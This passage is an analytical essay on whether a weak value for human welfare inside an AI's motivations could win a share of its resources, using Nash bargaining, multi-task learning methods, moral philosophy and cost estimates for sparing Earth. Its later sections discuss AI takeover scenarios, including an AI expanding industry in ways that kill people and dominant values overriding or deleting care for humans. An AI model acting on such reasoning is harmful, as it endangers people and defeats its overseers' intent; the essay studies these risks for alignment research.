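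Shard theorists reply that a mind's existing values steer its reflection, so reflection isn't a separate process that later overrules them. The Alignment Forum's overview gives the example of someone who turns down a place at a top law school, although the money would help with their other goals. They dislike their own selfish streak and expect a career in corporate law to strengthen it. Their other values influence the choice now, which lets the person avoid a situation that would weaken those values later.

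This reply explains how a weak value could prevail. Unease about cruelty may combine with other motives, such as a wish to be fair and a wish to have friends, and together they may outweigh the enjoyment of it. The unease may also apply to more situations, or come with a better idea of where a habit is leading. K would then do best if it were linked to foresight early and if the AI had other values, such as honesty, that tended to support it.

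However, we can't conclude from the reply which value will win, because S can use foresight too, for instance by keeping the AI away from people. The overview also suggests that values may look for one policy that satisfies each value in the situations where that value applies, while leaving other situations open. K might then get its way in conversations with users but have no influence over what the AI does with an asteroid.

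So the third step is too strong. A weaker version is more plausible. Training also shaped the habits of thought that the AI reflects with, so its conclusions would still depend on its training, but nobody could infer them directly from how often each value had earned a reward. The overview expresses the hope that studying how reinforcement produces values will let developers increase the share that human values get, though it also says that shard theory is "probably not going to pan out".

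Researchers could test the second step by training several copies of a model on the same material, varying only how often or how early the training rewarded care for people. They could then put the copies in unfamiliar situations where this care conflicted with their other goals. If the second step is right, the copies with more of this training should favour people more often, and continue to do so after they have had time to reason about the conflict. If the difference disappeared after reasoning, that would mean training had affected the first reaction and not the bargaining weight.

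### More interests at the table

Turner is more optimistic about minds with many values. He claims that, all else being equal, the more interests at a bargaining table, the greater the chance that some of them are aligned with human interests. He also thinks it is substantially easier to align part of an AI's motivation perfectly than to align all of it.

The first claim resembles Christiano's argument from many independent preferences. It concerns only the chance that K exists, but extra interests also dilute K's weight. Suppose each of an AI's values has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being a care for humans, all values have equal weight, and nobody gets anything without an agreement. With 100 values, there is about a 9.5% chance that at least one is a care for humans, and if so, humans get slightly more than 1% on average. With 10,000 values, at least one almost certainly is,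 but humans can expect only about 0.1%. Averaged over all cases, humans get 0.1% with either number of values.

Having more values therefore makes a small share more reliable but doesn't increase the average share. This is a benefit if going from nothing to a little matters more than going from a little to a lot.

### Bargaining over each training update

Developers can also use Nash's formula during training. In *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022) studied networks that learn several tasks at once. A self-driving car's network, for example, may have to detect both lanes and other objects. For each task, the training program calculates a gradient, which can be drawn as an arrow. The arrow's direction shows which small change to the network would improve that task fastest, and its length shows the rate of improvement.

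The simplest way to combine the tasks is to add their gradients. Suppose two tasks have gradients at right angles, with lengths 100 and 1. The sum points almost exactly along the longer one, so the first task improves at 99.995% of its fastest possible rate and the second at only 1% of its own. The larger gradient dominates even if it is larger only because someone measured that task's errors in smaller units.

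Navon and colleagues' method, Nash-MTL, treats the tasks as parties bargaining over each update. A task's payoff is how much the update improves it, and if the tasks don't agree, the network stays as it is. Among updates of a given size, the method picks the one with the largest product of improvements. If g_i is the gradient of task i, the direction of this update is

Δ = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …, with w_i × (g_i · Δ) = 1 for every task.

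Task i improves by g_i · Δ, and its multiplier w_i is one divided by that improvement, so a task that the others hold back gets a larger multiplier. When the gradients are at right angles, each task's multiplier is one divided by its gradient's length, which cancels the differences in length. In the example with lengths 100 and 1, both tasks improve at about 71% of their fastest possible rates.

On QM9, a benchmark for predicting the properties of molecules, a network trained on the summed errors did 177.6% worse on average than separate networks each trained on one property. Nash-MTL reduced the gap to 62.0%, but a simple method that only removed differences in scale reduced it to 77.8%. So about six sevenths of the improvement seems to come from ignoring the size of the gradients, and the rest from bargaining in a fuller sense.

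Nash-MTL also accepts an update only if every task gains, which gives each task a veto. If one task measured how well the AI treated people, the method would reject small updates that improved everything else at people's expense. Ordinary summed training would accept them if the other gains were large enough.

The same research group soon gave up equal weights for cases where only one task matters. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (Shamsian, Navon and colleagues, 2023) studied networks that learn a main task with the help of auxiliary tasks. Its method, AuxiNash, uses the weighted Nash solution and adjusts the weights during training according to how much each auxiliary task helps the main task on data the network hasn't seen. In one demonstration with a helpful and a harmful auxiliary task, AuxiNash learned to disregard the harmful one.

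A small weight can have a disproportionately large effect in this setting. If the gradients are at right angles, a task with a weight of 0.01 improves at 10% of its fastest rate (0.1 is the square root of 0.01), while the main task still improves at 99.5% of its own. Turning an update slightly towards a second task slows the first very little. Dividing a fixed stock of resources is different, because every unit that K gets is a unit less for S. So a weak objective could noticeably affect what a network learned and still have little claim on the finished AI's resources.

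AuxiNash also illustrates a way of setting K's weight that would be bad for K. If the AI weighted each value by how much it helped with S's goals, K would lose weight as those goals came to depend on it less. K's leverage would also fall for the same reason, and both changes would reduce its share.

*Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) applied Nash bargaining to parts of a single model. A mixture-of-experts network contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each input. The method merges the experts by treating them as bargainers, much as Nash-MTL treats tasks. This is closer to bargaining inside a mind, but an expert is a set of parameters and may not have any value of its own.

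In all three methods, an algorithm computes the solution on the parties' behalf, and no task or expert refuses anything. The researchers judged Nash-MTL and AuxiNash by how well the networks performed their tasks. Those results don't show whether an objective that did well in the bargaining during training would keep the same weight when the finished AI had to choose between its goals.

### Does S have a reason to honour the weight?

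Suppose an AI discovers that its care for humans has a weight of 0.001 only because one training episode in a thousand happened to reward it. This accident is a poor argument for giving K nothing, because training produced S's values in much the same way. An AI that threw out every value with an accidental cause would have none left, including any it might use to decide which values to keep.

People often go on caring about something after learning why they care. Someone who supports a football team only because they grew up near its stadium doesn't usually stop when a friend points this out. Learning where a belief came from is more likely to undermine it. If K's weight is the AI's confidence that human welfare matters, and the AI finds that its training would have made it equally confident whether or not human welfare mattered, it has a reason to become less confident.

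Even if S can't dismiss K as an accident, though, that doesn't give S a reason to concede anything. If the weight comes from patience, S doesn't need a reason beyond its own incentive, since it concedes only as much as it would lose by holding out. If the weight is a credence, the AI has a reason to concede because it thinks human welfare might matter. A weight that only records past reinforcement provides neither an incentive nor a reason, so S could know exactly how often training had rewarded K and still ignore K.

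If S is a coalition of many values, its members might have a reason to respect the weights that training gave them. Suppose there are a thousand values with equal weights, including K, and each gets a thousandth of the resources. If the other 999 excluded K and divided its share, each would gain about a millionth. But the majority could later use the same argument to exclude any one of them, and that member would lose its whole thousandth. So a member benefits from excluding K only if doing so adds less than about one in a thousand to its own risk of exclusion. If K were the only value concerned with humans, the others might expect that treating it as an exception would add little to their own risk.

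## Whether a value with no leverage gets any share

Nash's rule seems to give K some protection, whatever sets K's weight. If some agreement would leave every party better off than disagreement, the solution gives every party a positive gain, however small its weight.

Suppose some feasible outcome gives K a gain of g over its fallback and S a gain of h, both above zero. The weighted product there is g^α × h^(1−α), which is positive. At any outcome where K gains nothing, the product contains the factor 0^α and is therefore zero, so Nash's rule never picks that outcome. The same holds for outcomes where S gains nothing, and for any number of parties, because a single zero factor makes the whole product zero.

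When the economist Mamoru Kaneko extended Nash's rule in 1980, he assumed that everyone gains. Vohra and Ray derive this from their other axioms. For example, suppose K and S have equal weights and the AI has two options. Option X gives K a gain of 0.1 and S a gain of 0.5, while option Z gives K nothing and S 0.9. Imagine a third option, Y, that gives K 0.01 and S 1. Y is better than Z for both, so the rule must rank Y above Z. But Y's product is 0.01 and X's is 0.05, so the rule ranks X above Y, and therefore above Z. Such a Y always exists, because it only has to be imaginable and K's gain from it can be as small as necessary.

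The proof guarantees K a positive expected gain, but it doesn't set a minimum size for that gain. If K's weight is 0.001 and X and Z are the only options, the rule still picks X, so S loses 0.4 and K gains 0.1. If the AI can also use a lottery, the rule picks X with a probability of only 0.00225, and K's expected gain falls to about 0.0002.

### The consent that the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if some agreement would make every party better off, including S. No agreement can do that if S can do equally well without K, so the guarantee assumes that S needs K's consent to something. Nash made this condition part of his definition of a bargaining problem, and Vohra and Ray impose it on the games they study.

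If S can reach its best outcome alone, the disagreement point is (0, 1). No feasible outcome gives S more than 1, so S never gains from an agreement, and the guarantee doesn't apply. If S wants all the resources, any division that gives K a share leaves S worse off than disagreement, so K gets nothing, whether its weight is 0.001 or 0.999.

If S falls just short of its best outcome, K's share is its weight times its leverage. This share shrinks smoothly to zero as S's dependence on K disappears.

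In *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, an essay on bargaining, Alice and Bob have to agree on how to split a pile of tokens. In an example from the discussion below the essay, Bob could turn the whole pile into $1 billion and Alice could turn it into $1. The essay's author thinks Bob should take all the tokens and pay Alice $500 million, because if either of them walks away, both get nothing. One commenter replied that a purely rational Alice should not ask for more than $1.

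But if Bob could pick up the tokens without asking Alice, his fallback would be $1 billion, and Alice would get nothing by the same reasoning that gave her half.

### When the others can manage without K

Having a say is easier to separate from contributing when there are three components. Suppose A and B together can produce one unit of value, but neither can produce anything without the other. The third component, K, adds nothing to what they make.

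If all three have to agree and have equal weights, each gets a third, because disagreement would leave all of them with zero. If K's weight were 0.001, its share would be 0.001. In both cases, K gets a share because it could veto the agreement.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives no component a veto. Each component gets the average amount it adds to the total when the components arrive one at a time in random order. A adds the whole unit if B is already there, which happens in three of the six possible orders, so A gets a half. B also gets a half. K never adds anything, so it gets zero. If A and B could produce only 1 − ε without K, K would add ε whenever it came last, which happens in a third of the orders, so it would get ε/3. This is again weight times leverage, with a weight of one third.

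Vohra and Ray's theory of bargaining with coalitions gives a third answer, and a surprising one. Each party's own fallback comes off the total as usual, and all three fallbacks here are zero. What A and B could get by walking out together is only a constraint. If they left, they would split the unit evenly, so they will walk out only if both are getting less than a half. It is therefore enough to satisfy one of them. If the agreement gives A a half, B and K can divide the other half equally, and K gets a quarter even though the others could do everything without it. (An agreement that gave B the half would work equally well.)

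At low weights, the possibility of exclusion barely reduces K's share. If K's weight is 0.001 and A and B split the rest equally, K gets 0.000999 by the same reasoning, compared with 0.001 when it had a veto.

Vohra and Ray require every group to divide its winnings by the same bargaining rule, which prevents B from luring A away from K. B, who is getting a quarter, could offer A 0.6 to leave K behind, and both would be better off. But A knows that once K is gone, the two of them would split the unit evenly, so A doesn't believe the offer. An earlier solution by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel lets groups threaten any division of what they can make by themselves, and under it K gets nothing. In one of Vohra and Ray's examples, two parties can make 0.8 by themselves and all three can make 1. The third party gets 0.3 under their solution and 0.2 under Compte and Jehiel's.

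This seems unlikely to protect K inside a mind. A component can bargain only if it can keep to terms, and if A and B can do that, B's offer of 0.6 is believable. The protection also depends on A and B needing each other. If each could produce half a unit alone, either could leave, so any agreement would have to give each of them half, and K would again get nothing.

Vohra and Ray show that with equal weights, and payoffs that the parties can transfer freely, their solution always belongs to what they call constrained egalitarianism, in which a group divides things as equally as it can without provoking some of its members to leave. They do not think of the result as a reward for power either. K's quarter therefore depends on the components sharing a norm of equality, not on anything K has done to earn it or could do to enforce it.

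A party that contributes nothing can still get a share if it would otherwise cause trouble for the others. Vohra and Ray describe three firms that can make the same product at a cost of 2, 3 and 4 per unit. If they form a cartel, the lowest-cost firm makes all the output and the profit is 16. With equal weights, the highest-cost firm still gets 3, in effect for staying out of the market, because outside the cartel it would compete with the others and bring down the price. K could expect similar treatment only if it could interfere with S.

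K's share depends largely on whether S is one party or a coalition. *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra, 2024), an earlier version of the theory, defines a party's disagreement payoff as what it gets when no group has formed. In a mind, that would mean no two values were cooperating. If S's values stopped cooperating whenever K refused an offer, S's ability to act alone would be a coalition's threat, and K might get something close to its weight. But if S's values already work through a single planner, K's refusal gives them no reason to stop cooperating, so the disagreement point is (0, 1) or very near it.

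### The weak in moral philosophy

David Hume considered this kind of exclusion in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among people, but so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He concluded that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would place no restraint on us, and they could own nothing.

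Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls the passage controversial and reads Hume as making rough equality of power a condition of justice. Annette Baier's essay *Hume on Resentment* points out that the creatures are rational, so they can obey rules, give up possessions and resent their position. Yet they are neither parties to the conventions of justice nor beneficiaries of them. K could likewise rank outcomes, foresee the results of refusing and keep every promise it made, and still get no share because its refusal would not change the outcome.

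In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier based a moral theory on bargaining. He thought that rational people would accept moral constraints because everyone who accepted them would benefit, which leaves out anyone who has no benefits to offer. In his story of purple people and green people, morality does not restrict what the purple people do to the green people if they have nothing to gain from them, or can get what they want from them without giving anything in return. The second possibility matters for K because S may be able to use whatever K contributes without K's permission.

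Gauthier accepted that this had uncomfortable results. He thought the main problem concerned people with disabilities so severe that they would never contribute, rather than old people, who had earned their benefits by working earlier. By analogy, a K that had helped S early on could count as having earned its share, but only if S treated past contributions as binding.

In a 1990 essay, partly reprinted in Farrelly's *Contemporary Political Theory* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan attacked this way of thinking, which he called justice as reciprocity. Under it, only people who contribute to the gains from cooperation, or at least could, have any right to a share of society's resources. Buchanan pointed out that even in a rich society, someone with a severe lifelong disability would then have no right to the most minimal support. If the same test applied to all rights, as he took Gauthier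 to believe, using such people in experiments on pain would violate nobody's rights.

Gauthier's Lockean proviso, which applies before any bargain, forbids people to improve their own position by coercing others or making them worse off in certain other ways. But Buchanan argues that Gauthier's bargainers accept the proviso only because a bargain that began with coercion would be unstable, so they have no reason to observe it towards someone they never expect to bargain with. If Buchanan is right, the proviso would not stop S from threatening K when S never expects to bargain with K.

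Buchanan also objects that whether people can contribute depends partly on how society organises its work. Someone with dyslexia and a mild intellectual disability may be unable to take part in an economy that relies on written contracts, but might be a full member of a group of hunter-gatherers. More capable people may prefer the complicated economy because they get more out of it, even though it shuts others out. If so, it is unfair to treat the people it shuts out as if they had nothing to offer.

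The same is true of K. An AI that nurses people might work badly without K, while an AI that designs computer chips might work just as well without it. If S determines which projects the AI takes on, S could be part of the reason K is useless.

I find these objections convincing as criticisms of a theory of justice, but they do much less to show that K would get anything. Buchanan argues that people's rights should depend on their needs and other features of their own, not on what they can do for others. An AI could understand that argument and still not act on it, unless some value with influence over its behaviour gave it a reason to. *Justice through trust* (2005) proposes basing the social contract on a culture of trust so that it no longer excludes disabled people. Such a contract would help K only if S had some reason to be trustworthy towards a value it doesn't need.

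Human societies support many people who will never contribute economically, so weakness doesn't always lead to exclusion. But those people often have relatives who vote and pay taxes, and most voters know that they could become disabled themselves. Some of the support also comes from plain concern for others. If K has no allies and S has no such concern, the human example gives little reason to expect K to get a share.

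### Resources that nothing else wants

K could still get something that S has no use for. Suppose that besides the one unit that is worth something to both components, the AI has another hundredth of a unit that is worth nothing to S. S would lose nothing if K got that hundredth, even if S could reach its best outcome alone.

Nash's rule doesn't settle who gets the extra hundredth. At (0, 1) S can't gain, so the product of the two parties' gains can't exceed zero. Nash's Pareto axiom doesn't settle it either, since it rules out an outcome only if another is better for both parties. A slightly stronger version also rules out an outcome if another is better for one party and no worse for the other. Under that version, K gets the entire hundredth, whatever its weight.

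If K also had a little leverage, the spare resources could replace its bargained share instead of adding to it. Suppose K's weight and leverage are both 0.001, so it would normally get a millionth. If K can get the spare hundredth only by agreeing, agreement already gives it far more than its weight would justify, and Nash's rule gives it none of the contested unit. If K would get the spare hundredth anyway, it gets the millionth as well.

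This route assumes that S is completely indifferent, which is a lot to assume about a party that represents everything else the mind wants. An S that wants to prove as many theorems as possible can use any energy it can reach. Using resources also takes effort, and some people in the debate about AI kindness argue that even working out how much sunlight to leave for humans would take more computation than the result was worth to the AI. A slight preference for simpler plans would be enough to end the indifference.

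Even if S is truly indifferent between some plans, this helps K only if K breaks the ties. Most of the plans that suit S equally well might do nothing for humans, so a random choice among them could leave humans with nothing. When K does get the spare resources, its bargaining position isn't the reason, because a mind that ranked plans by S and used K only to break ties would treat humans the same way.

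### An S that wants K to have something

S might also give K a share because it wants to. By definition, S contains no direct care for existing humans, since any such care would count as part of K and increase K's weight. But S could value fairness among the AI's components, or want K to be satisfied for its own sake, much as people sometimes carry out a dead parent's wishes without sharing them.

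A slight wish of this kind may change nothing. Suppose S values each unit that K receives a tenth as much as a unit it keeps. Handing over a unit still leaves S worse off by 0.9, so S keeps everything. S would give K something if it cared most about the first bit K received. For example, if K gets x and S's payoff is

1 − x + 0.1√x,

then S does best by giving K 0.0025 of the resources. It would do this even if K had no leverage and almost no weight, so K's share would not come from bargaining at all. K would simply be one of the things S spends resources on.

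This partly shifts the problem from K to fairness. If S is a coalition, fairness is one of its values, and if all the others could ignore it, it would have as little leverage as K. But fairness might have leverage that K lacks, because it would reassure the coalition's members that none of them would be excluded next.

Fairness of that sort would probably not extend to K. The members need to be fair only to values whose departure would hurt them, which is the same restriction Gauthier makes. K would benefit if training had given the AI a broader idea of fairness, under which any value deserves something just because it is one of the AI's values.

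### Adding up instead of bargaining

A mind that maximises a weighted sum of its values has no disagreement point and doesn't need agreement between them, so K's weight counts even if K couldn't obstruct anything. But when K and S compete for the same resources and payoffs are linear, K gets none of them if its weight is below one half.

If K's weight is 0.001, maximising the weighted sum benefits K whenever K would gain more than 999 times what S would lose. Suppose an AI is planning a pipeline through a village, and if the pipeline went round, S would lose a ten-millionth of a unit and K would gain a thousandth. The gain is 10,000 times the loss, so the AI goes round. Under Nash's rule with the disagreement point at (0, 1), it would go straight through, because going round would leave S with less than it could get alone. How often K would benefit from the weighted sum depends on how much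 S must give up for the AI to satisfy a care for humans.

K may also be safer in a mind that maximises a sum than in a bargain. In a bargain, a dominant party gains by removing a weak one that takes anything from it. A mind that maximises a sum has no separate S to make that decision. It would judge a plan to delete K by the same sum, which includes K, and would normally reject the plan if it led to a future that scored worse.

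All this assumes that the mind can compare K's payoffs with S's, a comparison that Nash's rule doesn't need. In a weighted sum, measuring K's payoff in units a tenth the size has the same effect as multiplying K's weight by ten. The result therefore depends on the scale, which most likely comes from training and might not favour K.

Weights could make bargaining possible again. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* discusses an approach by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, in which an AI acts for several people and gives more weight over time to those who predict events better. In effect, they bet their influence over the AI on their predictions. The essay suggests that agents could also compensate each other with weight. If an AI's values could do this, K could give up influence over decisions that hardly affect humans in return for more influence over decisions that do affect them.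 But S would have to treat K's weight as belonging to K. If S could ignore that weight, it would have no reason to trade for it.

### Agreeing before any value is strong

S might accept terms that protect weak values if it didn't yet know that it would be the strong one. John Rawls used a similar idea to work out what a just society would be like. As Farrelly explains, Rawls imagined people choosing their society's basic principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own social position or natural talents. Rawls thought they would choose principles that made the worst-off members as well off as possible. John Harsanyi doubted that it was rational to focus on the worst case.

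The veil of ignorance can't hide from a value what it wants, because it would then no longer be a value. So suppose K and S know what they want but not which of them training will make dominant, and that the dominant one will take everything unless they agree otherwise. If each has an even chance of becoming dominant and cares only about its worst case, they will agree to split the resources equally.

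If they instead maximize their expected payoffs, the outcome depends on whether those payoffs have diminishing returns to resources. With linear payoffs, a guaranteed half is worth as much as an even chance of everything, so neither gains by agreeing to split. If payoffs are the square root of resources, a guaranteed half is worth about 0.71, while the gamble is worth only 0.5.

The deal can work even if K expects to be weak. Suppose K has one chance in a thousand of becoming dominant. With square-root payoffs, that chance is worth 0.001 to K, while a guaranteed thousandth of the resources would be worth about 0.032. S would also gain by giving up that thousandth in return for certainty, because its payoff would rise from 0.999 to about 0.9995. K has some leverage because S needs K's consent to insure itself against ending up with nothing.

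Like any early deal between K and S, this one has problems of timing and commitment. K and S would have to be able to bargain before training settled how strong each was, and S would have to keep the deal after it knew it had won.

Someone also has to decide who is included behind the veil. Farrelly notes that Rawls designed his theory for a society of "normal, fully cooperating members". Critics objected that this left out people with severe disabilities, who seem to need the protection most. A mind could likewise have a rule that protects every value it recognises, but not recognise K as a value.

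Developers might be better placed than the values themselves to make the choice. Early in training, they may not know which values will dominate an AI, and they could train it to reserve something for each value they can identify. If that worked, K's share would come from the developers' training, and would last only as long as the AI kept behaving as trained.

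## How much a small share would buy for humans

Many of the examples so far left K with a millionth of the AI's resources or less. That is next to nothing for a value that can always use more, such as a wish to prove theorems, but it might be enough for K if the total is very large. K concerns only the welfare of existing humans, and there are about eight billion of them. Once they have what they need, extra resources may not satisfy K any further. K would then be satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources satisfies it completely.

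### The satiation threshold

Let s be the cost of satisfying K completely, as a fraction of all the AI's resources. K's payoff is x/s while its share x is below s, and 1 from there on. S's payoff is still 1 − x, and K has a fallback of zero. Below s, Nash's rule maximises

(x/s)^α × (ε − x)^(1−α).

Dividing by s only changes the unit of K's payoff, so the answer is the same as before, x = αε. If αε is more than s, the agreement stops at s, because anything further would cost S something and gain K nothing. K therefore gets everything it wants whenever

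αε ≥ s.

We can think of αε as K's budget, the most that S will give up for K's sake.

If the budget is smaller than s, K can buy part of what it wants, provided that the good comes in parts. If it's all or nothing, the two components can agree on a lottery that grants it with probability p. K's expected payoff is then p and S's expected cost is ps. Maximising p^α × (ε − ps)^(1−α) gives

p = αε/s.

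S's expected loss is again αε, so K in effect uses its whole budget for a chance to win the lottery. If K wins, S loses the full s. When s is less than ε, S would still rather accept that loss than go back to deadlock. When s is more than ε, S would do better to break the agreement, so the lottery works only if S can bind itself beforehand.

Nash's rule rates a lottery and a guaranteed share as equally good if they give each party the same expected payoff. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this is a defect. They imagine a donor, torn between poverty and animal welfare, who wants to split a budget between the two. Nash's rule would rate a weighted coin toss that gives one cause the whole budget just as highly, but they doubt that most people who like splitting would be equally happy with the toss. For K, the two options might be saving a fifth of humanity for certain and a one-in-five chance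 of saving everyone.

### Leaving Earth its sunlight

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) provides a figure that can serve as s. Suppose an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and must leave a gap for Earth to keep its sunlight. Earth's disc has an area of πr², where r is Earth's radius, and a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance d has an area of 4πd². Leaving the gap therefore means giving up r²/(4d²) of the Sun's output. With r = 6,400 km and d = 150 million km, this is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion.

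If α is 0.001, K's budget is large enough for the gap as long as ε is at least 0.00000045. An ε of 0.000001 is enough, although S would then lose only a millionth by failing to agree. With an ε of 0.0000001, K's budget is less than a quarter of what the gap requires, and Earth has about a 22% chance of keeping its light. A gap 22% as large would be no use, because the planet would freeze. If K's budget were a trillionth, the level Christiano and Soares disagreed about, the chance would be about 0.2%.

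Yudkowsky used the figure to argue that an AI would not leave the gap, in reply to people who claimed that superintelligent AIs would leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is so big. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, but he won't send you $77 just because he can afford to. Yudkowsky limited the analogy to goals that Arnault doesn't have. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, and Yudkowsky thinks the outcome depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. An AI with a care component does want to spare Earth, at least slightly, so the analogy doesn't settle what it would do. If K had no leverage, though, its budget would be zero, and it couldn't secure even this small share for humans.

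### What the figure leaves out

The gap only provides light, and S may also want what Earth is made of. Earth has about half the mass of the four rocky planets. If S could never leave the solar system and needed rock, s would be about 0.5. With a weight of 0.001, K would then have at most a 0.2% chance of saving the planet, even with full leverage. An AI that could reach other stars would have far more rock, so s would be far smaller.

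Sparing humans may set an AI back more through delay than through the sunlight and rock it gives up. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which the AI safety organisation describes as low-effort and very speculative, considers an AI that expands its industry as fast as it can. By default this would kill everyone, perhaps by boiling the oceans. Keeping people alive would slow the AI down, probably by less than a month, and would mean giving up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Redwood Research thinks preserving the Earth as well would probably still take less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads, which are digital copies of their brains, might take about a trillionth.

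These estimates assume that S is patient. If S discounts the future at a rate of r_S per year, it loses about r_S/12 of everything by waiting a month. At 5% a year, that is 0.4%, about nine million times what it would lose by giving up the sunlight. With α fixed at 0.001, K would have at most a 24% chance of getting S to wait.

However, impatience also weakens S as a bargainer. If patience sets the weights, as in Rubinstein's model, α is r_S/(r_S + r_K). The condition αε ≥ r_S/12 then becomes

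ε ≥ (r_S + r_K)/12.

If K discounts at 10% a year, it needs an ε of about 0.008 when S is extremely patient, and about 0.0125 when S discounts at 5%. S's impatience raises K's budget almost as fast as it raises the amount K must spend. But K must now be able to make S lose about 1% of everything, which takes thousands of times more leverage than K needed for the sunlight.

K's budget would also do very little for people during a struggle for power. If sparing people reduced S's chance of winning by one percentage point, s would be about 0.01, and a weight of 0.001 would give people at most a 10% chance. A race between several AIs could have the same effect, because even a short delay might make one of them lose most of what it hoped to gain. Redwood Research adds that an AI might never get round to such a tiny priority, since people and organisations are bad at attending to things unrelated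 to their main work, even when these would take few resources. It guesses a roughly 70% chance that AIs which took over would have some small motive to keep humans alive, from caring or from trade with others, and that this would be enough to protect people from industrial expansion. It still expects about half of all people to be killed, mainly because they could also die in the takeover itself.

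A billionth of a huge future could also be an entire galaxy, as one critic of this line of argument pointed out. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents doesn't spend 1% of the fruit budget on apples, and an AI might likewise want Earth to survive but want an extra galaxy more. The reply was that "slight caring" here meant a willingness to give up a billionth of whatever there is. The critic thought this made sense for a parliament of subagents but not for a typical AI trained by reinforcement learning.

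I think that is the right place to draw the line. Under Nash's rule, only the fraction s matters, however many galaxies there are, because the rule doesn't require K's and S's payoffs to be compared in a common unit. In a mind that maximises a weighted sum and puts a fixed value on Earth, the value of a galaxy could outweigh K's payoff.

### Compromises that cost S little

K's budget determines how much S gives up, but not how much K gains. The 70% compromise from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt helps K because it gives K 0.7 while S loses only 0.3. With a weight of 0.01 and zero fallbacks, K has a budget of 0.01, which is enough for a one-in-thirty chance of the compromise, worth about 0.023 to K. Without the compromise, the same budget would get K only 0.01.

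Uploads could be a compromise of this kind. If K thought survival as an upload was 70% as good as keeping Earth, and S had to give up only a trillionth to provide it, a budget of a trillionth would secure it for everyone. The same budget spent on sunlight would provide only the 0.2% chance. Soares has said that most people he meets doubt that an upload of them would be them, and if K agreed, it would see little value in the offer.

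The components may not notice a good compromise at first. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) studies agents who think more carefully about what they want before they act. In its opening example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. They assume they must split it or fight over it, until they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind.

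To model this, London and Mohseni start with two parties who divide a single resource by Nash's rule. The resource turns out to have two dimensions, which the parties can divide separately and may value differently. London and Mohseni conclude that both parties can expect to gain from dividing the dimensions separately, and to gain more when their priorities differ more. In the best case, each party cares only about the dimension the other doesn't value and gets all of it, which doubles both payoffs. K and S might make a similar discovery about Earth if K cared about the surface, where people live, and S cared only about metal deep underground that it could remove without disturbing anyone.

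The theorem assumes that the parties start out with equal fallbacks and equal weights, so it doesn't directly apply to K. The proof also relies on the claim that enlarging the set of possible agreements never hurts either party under Nash's rule, which isn't true in general. Suppose that K has a weight of 0.1, both fallbacks are zero, and Nash's rule picks the best compromise found so far, which gives K 0.7 and S 0.95. If the AI, after more thought, finds a plan that gives K 0.6 and S 1, Nash's rule switches to it, and K loses a seventh of what it had. Symmetric parties can still expect to gain on average, since each is as likely as the other to be the one that loses, but K can't count on this.

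### One bargain or many

The condition αε ≥ s assumes that K and S bargain over everything at once, because it measures both K's budget and the cost of helping humans as fractions of everything the AI has. If they bargained over Earth's sunlight alone, with α at 0.001 and ε at 0.000001, K would have one chance in a billion of keeping it. With the same α and ε, K would be certain to keep it if a single bargain covered at least 45% of the Sun's output.

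As with the hundred decisions earlier, K does better in the larger bargain because it can trade. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is equally torn between a utilitarian theory and common-sense morality. If we count each theory's worst result as 0 and its best as 20, their payoffs are:

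| Jenny's choices | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 20 | 0 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | 19 | 19 |
| Kill one, fund the homeless | 1 | 1 |
| Let two die, fund the homeless | 0 | 20 |

If the theories bargain over each choice separately, Jenny tosses a fair coin for each under Nash's rule, and each theory gets an expected 10 points. If they bargain over both choices together, she lets the two die and funds the extinction work, and each theory gets 19.

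The difference is larger when one side is weak. When the common-sense theory has a weight of 0.01 and both theories have fallbacks of zero, bargaining over each choice separately gives it a 0.01 probability of winning each one, for an expected 0.2 points. In a joint bargain, it gives up its claim on the donation and gets a 20% chance of the compromise, for an expected 3.8 points. The utilitarian theory loses an expected 0.2 points either way. With a weight of 0.05 or more, the common-sense theory gets the compromise for certain.

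Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a weakness of Nash's rule as a guide for people, because nobody can consider all of life's decisions together and there is no privileged way to group them. An AI could probably plan across more decisions at once than a person can. But if it settles each conflict between its values as it arises, K will lose nearly every conflict that matters to humans, and K's claims on distant galaxies won't help.

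### What K would spend the money on

All these calculations assume that K's payoff rises and falls with how well humans are doing. In his exchange with Christiano, Soares accepted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents in exactly the right way, there was a decent chance that people alive now would enjoy their future. But he thought the AI was very unlikely to do this in the right way.

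One of his worries was that granting people's wishes can ruin them. If an AI gave everyone whatever they asked for, only the most careful and conscientious people might come through alive and well. Teenagers often have foolish philosophies, and some would commit to them permanently if they had the power. It isn't obvious how to satisfy a baby's preferences, or whether doing so would involve letting the baby grow up.

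The other worry was that the AI might prefer something close to human welfare over human welfare itself. Soares said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if he could spend it on helping them develop into beings who understood friendship. He expected people who met a young alien civilisation would also rather teach it about friendship than grant its wishes. He therefore doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense at all, which weakens the argument that kindness must be fairly common because it arose in us. An AI would have its own ideas about what counts as an agent and how to do right by one. Soares thought most such ideas, pursued to the limit, would not leave humans around.

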